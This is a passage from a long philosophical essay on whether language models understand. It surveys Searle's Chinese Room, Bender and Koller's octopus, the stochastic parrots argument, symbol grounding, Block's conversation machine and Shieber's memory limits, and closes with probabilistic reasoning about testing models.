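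He still considers the word "really" misleading in "Does it really understand?", because it suggests a hidden thing that the answer must match. But he thinks the question can be a useful request for more information, for example about how the model works. His example was the unusual method that Anthropic's researchers found a model using to add 36 and 59. He took this as a reason to say that the model does understand, though in a very peculiar way. He remained more reluctant to say that a basic text chatbot "knows" things about boilers, however well it discusses the pipes in his house.

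On this deflationary account, what happens inside the model still matters. A discovery about its mechanism can make us more or less willing to use the word "understanding", even though the word doesn't name that mechanism. Shanahan explained "really" in much the same way in a 2022 footnote, where he wrote that to ask whether something really has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing.

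### Cappelen and Dever's literal reading

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think that models understand requests, but for a very different reason. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that "ChatGPT understood my question" is literally true. They think we can see this without first having a theory of understanding, just as a biologist can find frogs without first having a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by getting Mandarin speakers to talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about what the rules of any language are.

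They then argue from understanding to knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and so has beliefs about it. Answering is an action, and actions indicate intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they leave consciousness aside.

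Cappelen and Dever treat what a model does as evidence of its mental states, not as what those states consist in, so their account is not deflationary. They can accept that a system could behave like a person and have no mind, but on their view that possibility alone does not discredit the evidence. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we don't stop suspecting him because an innocent person could conceivably be in the same position. To clear him, we would need a specific reason to think the evidence is misleading.

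They also argue that people who say such things aren't speaking loosely. If someone says their fridge is angry and a friend asks whether fridges can really get angry, they will admit they only meant that the ice machine had broken. If someone says ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really told them, they will probably say yes and describe the directions. We can also say "Simon and ChatGPT answered our question", which would be odd if only Simon had literally answered it. These examples are good evidence that people mean such claims literally, but the claims could still be false.

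Cappelen and Dever argue that people are probably right because we detect minds so reliably. We hardly ever treat a person as mindless or a fridge as a thinker, and they would put our reliability well over 99%. The chatbot ELIZA, which produced canned replies in the 1960s, fooled some people only briefly. But we built up this record almost entirely on people, animals and ordinary objects, not on systems trained to write like people. That training is the kind of specific reason for doubt that Cappelen and Dever ask for.

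Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we detect minds only by recognising people, in which case our record with people would be no evidence of how well we judge machines. They reply that we also ascribe mental states to very strange creatures in fiction. This shows that we are willing to ascribe minds to things unlike us, but not that we do so accurately, because a story's author decides which characters have minds.

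The same problem affects Cappelen and Dever's evidence about how common this way of talking is. They cite a 2024 study of more than 600,000 research papers, which found that language that treats technology as human had become steadily more common, especially in papers about language models. They take this to support the view that a wide range of people observe the same thing. Keller and Eisenmann mention a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended removing such language from scientific papers. We would need to know whether the descriptions are accurate before we could count the papers as evidence for Cappelen and Dever or as examples of a bad habit.

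*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts part of their diagnosis. It agrees that traditional philosophical accounts of language and mind build in assumptions about human beings, so a model might fail to fit an account merely because it isn't human. That is a reason to reconsider the accounts, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are good evidence of beliefs and desires.

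Shanahan now disagrees with Cappelen and Dever less about the word "understand" than about what follows from applying it to a model. Cappelen and Dever find it hard to take seriously anyone who grants that a model understands and answers questions but denies that it knows or believes anything. They point out that we give students exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge, and that if a model had no knowledge, its run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke. But correct answers without knowledge need not be a fluke. An encyclopedia, to which Shanahan compared a bare language model, contains correct answers because people wrote them down.

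If we apply Chalmers's test here too and drop the words "know" and "believe", part of the disagreement disappears, because both sides accept that a chatbot can give good directions and that a text-only chatbot can't go and look at a pot. They could still disagree about whether a model that gives correct answers will use the same information when it plans or acts, defend it under pressure, and revise it when a photograph or a web search shows it is wrong. Cappelen and Dever expect abilities like these to occur together, as they usually do in people. Current models can search the web, read photographs and carry out long tasks, so researchers can check how often these abilities occur together in them.

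## Arguments that language models only appear to understand

Some critics would deny that a chatbot understands even if it passed all of these checks. They think that something other than understanding explains its answers, or that nothing built and trained as it was could understand. Philosophers call these debunking arguments. The best-known examples are the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), the octopus thought experiment by the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), and the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender and three other colleagues (2021).

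### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, though the story didn't include that detail. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones he returns are answers, as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding any Chinese.

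He later set out the argument in steps:

1. A program is purely formal. It manipulates symbols by their shape and not by what they mean.
2. Thoughts have content, which means that they are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to make them about anything.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The story supports step 3. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine that does. But he thought that a thinking machine would need the brain's causal powers, and that a program alone doesn't supply them.

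According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system, not the man, understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

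This answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would too. But if asked in English what he likes to eat, he might say hamburgers. Asked in Chinese, he might follow the rules and produce the symbols for dumplings, without knowing that he has mentioned food. The memorised system's answers aren't his, so his ignorance doesn't show that the system understands nothing. Searle considered the idea of two subsystems in one head and objected that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives good answers, when the question at issue is whether good answers are enough. He is right that his opponents can't assume they are, but he also hasn't shown that the man's ignorance carries over to the system, as his own argument requires.

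The robot reply accepts that the man in the room understands nothing, but proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected with things like hamburgers. Searle responded first that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because it adds a causal relation with the outside world. Second, he argued that the man would understand no more than before, since he doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives come from a camera or that some of those he returns move the robot's arms. The first point is fair, but it doesn't count against a system that does have a camera. The second is open to the same objection as his answer to the systems reply, because the question is now whether the robot understands.

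### Does the argument need a rule book?

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room persuades people because it is based on how AI worked in 1980. Somebody else wrote the rule book in advance, and nothing in it relates the symbol for "mountain" to the symbol for "river". The man in the room also can't tell whether he is answering a question about emotions or geography. By contrast, nobody wrote a language model's rules, and training places related words near one another in vector space. Kim gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2). The network learned a method based on waves of different frequencies, which nobody had programmed and was not in the training data.

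Searle could accept all this, because his first premise covers any program, whoever or whatever wrote it. The man could also work through a language model's calculation by hand, using the weights instead of the rule book. Kim allows that the formal argument may survive. But a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so at one a second, without sleep, the man would take more than 6,000 years to produce one token. It is hard to see why anyone would ask him whether the system understands Chinese. The story therefore gives Searle's third premise little support, though this doesn't show that the premise is false.

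### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how each person will respond to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to one islander in the other's place. It does well at small talk. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and can't help.

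The reasoning behind the story runs as follows:

1. A language pairs forms, such as sounds and written marks, with meanings. What speakers mean is usually about something outside language.
2. A model trained to predict text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to recover the meanings paired with them.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it processes.

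Bender (2026) still presents the argument this way in her lecture slides. She also rejects the comparison with children, who learn language through rich social interaction and not by predicting strings.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. The octopus fails partly because the islanders had never discussed bears, whereas a language model's training text contains many accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons. A current chatbot will give the islander sensible advice. Bender and Koller expected this where the training text contained similar conversations, and did not count it as grasping meaning. Their position is consistent, but it changes the argument. If the octopus's failure was supposed to show what a system can't learn from form alone, then a system that learned from form and succeeds is evidence against that claim, at least when the question is new. If success wouldn't count as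 understanding either, then the story illustrates a view about what meaning is, and the octopus's failure is not evidence for that view.

Bender and Koller also allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training included something besides form, to the extent that the addition reflected what speakers meant.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about whether language models were becoming too big, their environmental and financial costs, and the biases in text collected from the internet. In a passage on why fluent output could mislead people, Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving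 chance.

The argument starts from how people converse. A speaker who wants to get something across chooses words by considering what the listener knows, and the listener works out what the speaker probably meant. On this view, a language model has no such intention and no picture of its reader, since its training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. But readers can't easily stop interpreting its text as they would a person's, so they supply the meaning they find in it.

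Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that traces a line in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. We can see the line as a picture of Churchill, but the ant has never seen him and didn't intend to draw anything.

People readily attribute minds to the source of a text, as some of ELIZA's users did, so a reader's impression that somebody is behind the words is weak evidence that anybody is. But readers would have the same impression whether or not the model understood, so their habit doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. Some of the output's merits also don't depend on readers' interpretation. If a model writes a program that sorts a list of names correctly, the program works however people interpret it. If an ant traced one recognisable face, it would be a coincidence, but if it drew whichever politician we asked for, we would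 look for another explanation.

### Bender's position in 2026

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalls that people first used "stochastic parrots" to refer to the paper that introduced the phrase, and then to describe language models, until "the phrase outran the paper". Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

Bender still holds much the same view. In September 2026, Undark magazine published Sara Talpos's interviews with Bender and four other experts about whether AI can match human intelligence. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) reports that most of them consider human and machine intelligence fundamentally different, and that Bender sees a difference in how people attach meaning to words. Downes, who thinks the two are fundamentally the same, complains that the interviews don't explain what makes them different, and suspects that nobody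 knows how humans attach meaning to words. Bender's point about children partly answers this by identifying where people attach that meaning. But it doesn't explain what happens in the child, which we would need to know before concluding that nothing similar could happen in a machine.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing a system by what people build or use it to do, and avoiding metaphors about cognition. They accept that the resulting wording can be longer and clunkier. Someone following their advice would say that a tenant used a model to produce a summary of a lease, not that the model understood the lease.

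### Four kinds of debunking argument

Grzankowski and colleagues sort such arguments by asking two questions. Does the argument appeal to how the model was trained, or to how it works now? And does it make the mental state superfluous, because we can explain the behaviour without it, or rule the state out altogether? They give an example for each combination:

| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is ruled out |
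|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model's reports of conscious experience don't show that it is conscious, because it learned to predict text full of such reports. | A model's coherent text doesn't show that it understands language, because it learned by predicting words and not by talking with people whose intentions it had to work out. |
| **Mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions don't show that it has beliefs, because successful next-token prediction explains them fully. | A model's avoidance of "pain" in a game doesn't show that it can feel pain, because it only multiplies matrices and pain requires a body. |

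The parrot argument is the template for the top right-hand cell. Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument about mimics is close to the top left, since it explains a friendly greeting by the designers' purpose. Grzankowski and colleagues cite the Chinese Room as the classic case where understanding isn't needed to explain the answers, because the rule book accounts for them all. That leaves open whether the system understands anyway, but Searle drew the stronger conclusion that no program could be enough for understanding. Arguments from failed tests are a separate kind, because they are reasons to doubt that the model has shown the ability at all.

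To show that understanding is superfluous, a critic has to show that explanations with and without understanding compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and that the explanation without understanding is better. People usually defend that explanation as simpler, because it doesn't assume anything mental.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The first condition is difficult to meet. "Predicting the next word" describes a task, and there are many ways to do it. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a system has to get a sum right. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to draw a conclusion or do something that gives the same result. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting varied text partly consists of many small reasoning tasks like these. A model may not learn to reason from them, but the task doesn't prevent it from doing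 so. So a model can be both predicting the next word and understanding the argument, just as a person can be both filling in her tax return and adding up her expenses.

The two explanations would compete if the critic said more about *how* the model predicts. Suppose researchers find an exam question and its answer in the training text, and the model answers correctly only when the question is worded the same way. Then "it memorised the answer" competes with "it understands the subject", and is the better explanation. But it depends on facts about one model and one question, which a critic can't get from the general description of how language models are trained.

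Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that the two explanations plausibly compete when a model reports experiences, which is where the training objection is strongest.

As for the second condition, simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if they are equally good in other respects. Suppose a lawyer rewords a repair clause so that the landlord, not the tenant, has to pay for the roof. If we think the model understands the clause, we expect it to change its answer. If we know only that it predicts the next word, we can't tell whether it will, and whether or not it does, we can say afterwards that it predicted the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that such explanations are trivial because they fit whatever happens.

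*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a study by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues that predicted a specific kind of error from the training task. If a model has learned to produce probable text, it should do worse when the right answer is an improbable sentence, even on a task where probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a high-probability sentence and 13% of the time when it was a low-probability one. Later reasoning models do much better but still show the effect. So we can use facts about training to predict errors that we wouldn't predict from the claim that the model understands the cipher. But those facts don't explain how the model decoded any of the improbable sentences, and the errors don't by themselves show that it lacks understanding, just as misreading an unusual surname as a common one doesn't show that a person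 can't read.

### "It is only matrix multiplication"

A network applies its weights to a vector by multiplying the vector by a matrix, which is a table of numbers. It needs other operations between the layers to do anything complicated, because a stack of layers that only multiplied by matrices would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The slogan "it is only matrix multiplication" is therefore not quite true, but correcting it to "it is only arithmetic" doesn't change the argument.

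When a colleague explains a contract, electrical and chemical activity in her neurons produces every word. Few people conclude from this that she doesn't understand the contract. Most of us think accounts in terms of neurons and understanding describe the same events at different levels. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the critic must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human understanding too, or explain why the two accounts conflict for a machine but not for a person.

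Some philosophers think that physical explanations of what people say compete with explanations that appeal to understanding. If neural activity is enough to cause a person's words, her understanding can seem to play no part in causing them. Jerry Fodor thought that if his wanting something didn't literally cause him to reach for it, then almost everything he believed was false and "it's the end of the world". However that debate is resolved, it gives no reason to treat machines differently from people.

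Searle would take the other option and say that neurons have causal powers that arithmetic lacks. That is a possible view, but the argument then depends on the claim about causal powers. A critic has to defend that claim, and pointing out that the model does arithmetic doesn't do so.

On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the slogan to the statement that human behaviour is matter in motion, which applies to everything people do but doesn't help predict any of it. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could instead calculate exactly which probabilities a model will assign, but like Dennett's Martians they would have to start again for every new request. Describing the model as understanding requests is a quicker way to predict what it will do, if the description is accurate.

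### Arguments that rule understanding out

A critic who says that models *can't* understand has to name something that understanding requires and show that the model lacks it. Grzankowski and colleagues think both steps usually fail. The critic doesn't need to show that the explanations compete.

Bender and her co-authors say that a model has no picture of its reader's state of mind, but it is not obvious how they could know this. Developers adjust a chatbot using a second model that estimates which answers people will prefer, so a chatbot that kept track of what readers want would do better in training. Even in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, keeping track of what a character in a novel has found out should make it easier to predict what she says next. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that the later training matters much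 here, because earlier models that had not been through it handled meanings in a similar way. Describing how a model was trained doesn't settle whether it represents its reader, but researchers can look for such a representation inside it.

It is also hard to show that understanding requires whatever models lack. People disagree about whether consciousness requires a body, for example, so an argument against machines can't simply assume that it does. Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on the critic and call the prospects for such arguments bleak. But if cognitive scientists can't yet say what understanding requires, they can't say what is enough for it either, so both "models can't understand" and "models understand" remain unproved.

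### Must words connect to the world?

The most developed argument of this kind is about grounding. Harnad set out the problem in 1990 with a variation on Searle's story, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, so the learner could keep looking them up forever without learning what any of them stands for. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. Seeing and handling things could provide that meaning, and Bender and Koller would add speakers' intentions as another source.

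One reply is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this view to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022). Nobody has seen justice, a quark or a prime number. We understand "prime number" because we can connect it with division, factors and 1, and text is full of these connections. Linguists have long observed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and Schüle describes how language models use this by giving such words similar vectors. The resulting relations can match the world surprisingly well. In a 2021 study, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive colours.

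This reply is convincing for prime numbers and less so for red. A pattern of relations can also fit more than one thing. If we swapped "left" and "right" everywhere, along with everything that depends on them, the relations between words would stay the same. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something like this in 2022. They gave GPT-3 a small grid made of text, with a few examples of words such as "left" or "north", and asked it to use direction words that were not among the examples. It succeeded, even after they rotated the whole grid so that every word referred to a new direction. It failed when they assigned the words to directions at random.

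GPT-3 had apparently already learned how the directions relate to each other, and used a few examples to map those relations onto this grid. The dictionary story would not lead us to expect this, because someone who knew only which symbols go together would gain little from three or four examples. But GPT-3 did need the examples. The result suggests that text can supply most of the structure and that a little contact with the subject can connect that structure to it, although the grid here was itself only text.

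Another reply is that speakers don't have to ground their own words. All that many people believe about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him, and even this is arguably wrong, since Richard Dedekind had them first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they learned it through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since it learned them from our community. This also explains how the model differs from Putnam's ant, whose line has no connection with Churchill. A model writes "Churchill" because of what people wrote about him.

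A critic can object that a photocopier's output also depends on what people wrote. A speaker may need to intend to use a name as others do, and whether a model has such intentions is part of the dispute. A more serious limitation is that reference requires little understanding. I can refer to elms without being able to tell one from a beech, and nobody would say that I understand much about elms. Kim describes a similar distinction in work by Emma Borg, who argues that a model's output has real meaning because it belongs to an existing practice of communication, but treats whether the model has its own thoughts about things as a separate question. So if the reply works, it shows that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, but not that the chatbot understands them.

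### Images, tools and robot bodies

The octopus in Bender and Koller's argument had only the messages sent over a cable. A vision-language model also learns from photographs, so step 2 of the argument, that the model receives only forms, is not true of it. It can connect the word "bear" with what a bear looks like. By Bender and Koller's account, such a system might learn some meaning.

Searle would doubt that photographs help a model understand, because they reach it as numbers, like everything else. But the human brain receives only electrical pulses from the eyes, and people can still see. If the form of the signal were the problem, people would have it too. What the model does with the picture matters more, and training doesn't guarantee that it does much.

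Tools let language models act. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a system that deletes a file and then can't open it, so its use of "file" and "delete" has consequences it can observe. For words like these, the system's connection to what they refer to is arguably as direct as ours, since files exist on computers and the system handles them there. But the book notes that the feedback usually reaches the model as more text in its prompt, and changes its weights only if developers use the record for further training. It adds that a mistake can't hurt or kill the system, and that no known study has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words.

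Some models now take camera images and return commands for a robot's motors. This is close to what the robot reply proposed, and to Harnad's demand that a machine be able to sort and handle the things it talks about. A robot that fetches the right mug when asked has, by most standards, connected the word "mug" with mugs. But it would still have to learn words like "inheritance" and "Tuesday" mainly from language, as we do.

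Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In their view, an internal state is about something in the world if its function is to carry information about that thing, and it can acquire this function through feedback on whether the system was right about the world. Human ratings that reward true answers might provide such feedback to a model that only processes text, while a camera might provide none if nothing depends on what it shows. On this view, unlike Schüle's, later training could affect what a model's words mean. The view also gives researchers something more specific to check than whether a system has a body.

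### What a critic can still hold

Grzankowski and colleagues offer modest inflationism as a working hypothesis. They illustrate it with Fodor's account of belief, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something, can be true or false, and plays the usual part in causing behaviour. They claim that this account picks out something real and genuinely mental, which they call F-belief, even if human belief also involves self-awareness or emotion. In their view, if a language model has F-beliefs, we may say that it has beliefs in this sense.

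They see that this could become trivial, since anyone can define a thin sense of "belief" and then say that machines have it. They answer that Fodor's conditions isolate a core that human beliefs share, and so aren't arbitrary. A similar account of understanding might require representations that capture how the parts of a subject fit together and that guide what the system does. But their conclusion depends on models meeting such conditions, and they haven't shown that any particular model does.

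A critic can accept that a model has F-beliefs and still say that this isn't what people mean by "belief" or "understanding". This disagreement may be only about the word, as it could be for Ana and Ben. But if the critic thinks, like Searle, that understanding involves a conscious grasp of meaning, the disagreement is about more than the word, and the replies about grounding would not persuade them.

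Bender and Inie's advice about language can also hold even if the argument about parrots fails. A landlord who relies on a chatbot that misreads a lease is responsible for the mistake, and saying "the chatbot misunderstood" may make that easier to forget. This is a reason to be careful with the word, whatever is going on inside the model.

A critic can also argue more narrowly that a particular model doesn't understand leases. They could show that it finds the word "repairs", repeats what a standard lease says about repairs, and ignores the clause in the lease it was given. That would explain the model's answers without assuming it understands the lease, and would predict mistakes on leases where the repairs clause isn't standard.

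## Why competent behaviour does not settle what is inside

On a standard lease, a model that takes this shortcut gives the same answers as one that reads the repairs clause. Someone who has seen only its answers about standard leases might reason like this:

1. If the model understood leases, it would answer these questions correctly.
2. It answers them correctly.
3. So it understands leases.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first is consistent with a model answering correctly without understanding leases. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a street can also be wet because someone has washed a car.

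### How researchers argue from a match

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a related problem in research that uses artificial networks to explain the brain. Researchers often seem to start from the premise that if a network's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the network does what humans do. They then report a correlation and conclude that the network does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes that premise about anything as complex as a brain. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

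Some neural networks label ordinary photographs much as people do, but they clearly don't see as people do. They will call a panda a gibbon after someone changes the pixels in a way that no human viewer would notice. Researchers who find a mismatch like this usually conclude that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism. Guest and Martin consider this inconsistent, because the same researchers treat a match as showing that the network works like a brain.

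The reverse premise is much more plausible. If a network worked the way people do, its output would resemble theirs. A good match is then necessary for a shared mechanism but not sufficient, so inferring the mechanism from the match is affirming the consequent.

### Block's machine

We can easily think of several ways for a street to get wet, but it is harder to think of anything except understanding that could keep up a sensible conversation on any subject. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes something that could, at least in principle.

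In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for an hour, whatever the judge says.

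Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability at chess.

Block's machine is a harder case for ability-based accounts than LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, because LOOK-UP had gaps. The machine has a reply to everything, so no new question will expose it within the hour. Anyone who thinks understanding consists entirely of abilities has to say that the machine understands, or explain why this ability doesn't count.

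Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but he doesn't think the processing has to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were never intelligent. His argument therefore excludes one way of producing conversation but allows many others.

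### How big would it have to be?

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of those exchanges are gibberish that no judge would type, but leaving them out still leaves too many. If each word had only about 32 likely successors, there would be 32¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, exchanges. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour-long conversation.

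Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible conversation is about what the word means, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. Someone could add the condition that the system mustn't rely on an impossibly large memory. But Block thinks that adding this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the system.

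I think Block is right about the definition. But most people who are impressed by a chatbot are treating its conversation as evidence of understanding, not as the definition of it. When we weigh evidence, we can ignore explanations that the laws of physics rule out, just as a detective can ignore a suspect who could have reached the scene only by travelling faster than light.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this argument precise in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, then asks how long a real one could last in conversation. He first infers a general ability from a random sample of conversations, as a tester can with questions drawn at random from a domain. A system that could handle fewer than half of the things anyone might say would reply sensibly to at least 75 of 100 random openings less than about once in 500 attempts.

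A system that can handle half of all possible conversations by looking them up has to store about half of them, including the ones that never take place. The longest conversation it can manage is therefore roughly

t = log₂(S) / r

where S is the number of bits it can store and r is the rate at which speech carries information. Shieber puts r at about 17 bits per second, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000, so even an enormous increase in memory gains very little time.

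Shieber assumes the largest memory he can. Physicists expect that nothing could store information in a space smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. If every space of that size in the accessible universe held one bit, the total would be about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation. In a supplement to Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, he calculates that a universe ten times as old would add less than a second. A memory that big also couldn't reply in time, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Allowing for this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A memory with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would be enough for less than six seconds.

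Block suggested that his machine might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever its matter is made of. So a system that talks sensibly for several minutes about whatever a judge brings up isn't Block's machine, and current chatbots can do this for hours.

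### What is left once storage is excluded

Block argues that passing a Turing test is not enough for intelligence. Shieber claims only that this argument fails, and he allows that another might succeed.

His calculation also applies only if the judge is free to ask anything. A system can pass a fixed test of 1,000 questions by storing 1,000 answers, which any phone could do. Shieber also describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on subjects the system's builders have prepared for. A transcript of the demo may convince readers, but they can't tell from it how the system would handle other subjects. Screenshots of a model's answers can have the same limitation, which is a reason to try the model yourself before relying on them.

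A system might also combine a modest memory with methods cleverer than look-up but well short of understanding. Block himself suggested a hybrid that would store some conversations and use tricks like ELIZA's. He pointed out that it wouldn't have to be perfect, since real people misread sentences, get bored and change the subject.

The same question arises about language models, though they are not tables either. The blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, points out that a small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, that is less than one bit for every 100 tokens. The model can't have stored most of its training text, so it must have learned patterns that let it predict the text. The blogger concludes that the model probably models what people mean, because this is the most efficient way to predict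 what they will write next.

The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. Compression shows that the model has learned some regularities, which could be shallow ones. For example, the rule "tenants seldom pay for the roof" summarises thousands of leases in a few words and gives the right answer for most of them, but a model that relies on it will misread a lease that does make the tenant pay.

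Block also imagined a computer that simulates every particle in your body and uses the result to type exactly what you would have typed. It needs no table of conversations, so Shieber's limit doesn't apply. Block thought that when such a machine imitates you doing philosophy, it is arguably only calculating the paths of particles. This is much less persuasive than the toaster comparison, because everything that happens in your brain has a counterpart in the calculation. Shieber reports that Block later thought a similar claim about simulated people went too far.

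### From "proves" to "supports"

Success can't prove understanding, but it can be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the success would have been without understanding, as in the earlier example of a child who says "that hurts".

Suppose a model either understands leases or uses a shortcut, and we start out thinking that the two are equally likely. We give it an item from a familiar test. A model that understands would pass 95% of such items and a model with the shortcut would pass 90%. If it passes, the probability that it understands is

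0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

We have learned almost nothing. Now suppose we write a new kind of item, such as a lease with an unusual repairs clause, and the shortcut would pass only 30% of these. After a pass, the probability is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76

The table also shows what we should think if the model fails. All the percentages are invented.

| Kind of item | Passed with understanding | Passed with the shortcut | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
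|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| New | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

Three passes on new items would raise the probability from 50% to about 97%, while ten passes on familiar ones would raise it only to 63%. Both figures assume that the items are independent tests, which is often false. If a shortcut works on one standard lease, it will probably work on the next, so a high score on hundreds of similar questions may be little more evidence than a single pass. To get close to 97%, a tester needs items that differ from one another as well as from the familiar ones.

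This is close to what philosophers of science call severe testing. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an article by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who apply the idea to image classifiers. These classifiers recognise objects about as well as people do, and many researchers have inferred that they do it in a similar way. Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for that inference remarkably weak.

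Real cases are harder because nobody can list all the alternatives. Suppose a third possibility is some unfamiliar process that we wouldn't call understanding but that also passes 95% of the new items. If each possibility starts at one third, a pass leaves understanding and the unfamiliar process at 43% each and the shortcut at 14%. More passes will eliminate the shortcut, but they will never distinguish between the other two. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Someone with an ability-based account will say that the unfamiliar process is understanding too, provided that it succeeds wherever understanding would. Someone with a model-based account needs evidence from inside the system to tell the two apart.

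We may also be unsure what the test measures. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave an early model, GPT-3, a written version of the false-belief test used with children. For example, after a story in which Anna moves Sean's book while he is out, GPT-3 had to complete the sentence "Sean thinks the book is in the". The researchers wrote new stories so that the answers couldn't be in the training text. GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people who had passed an attention check.

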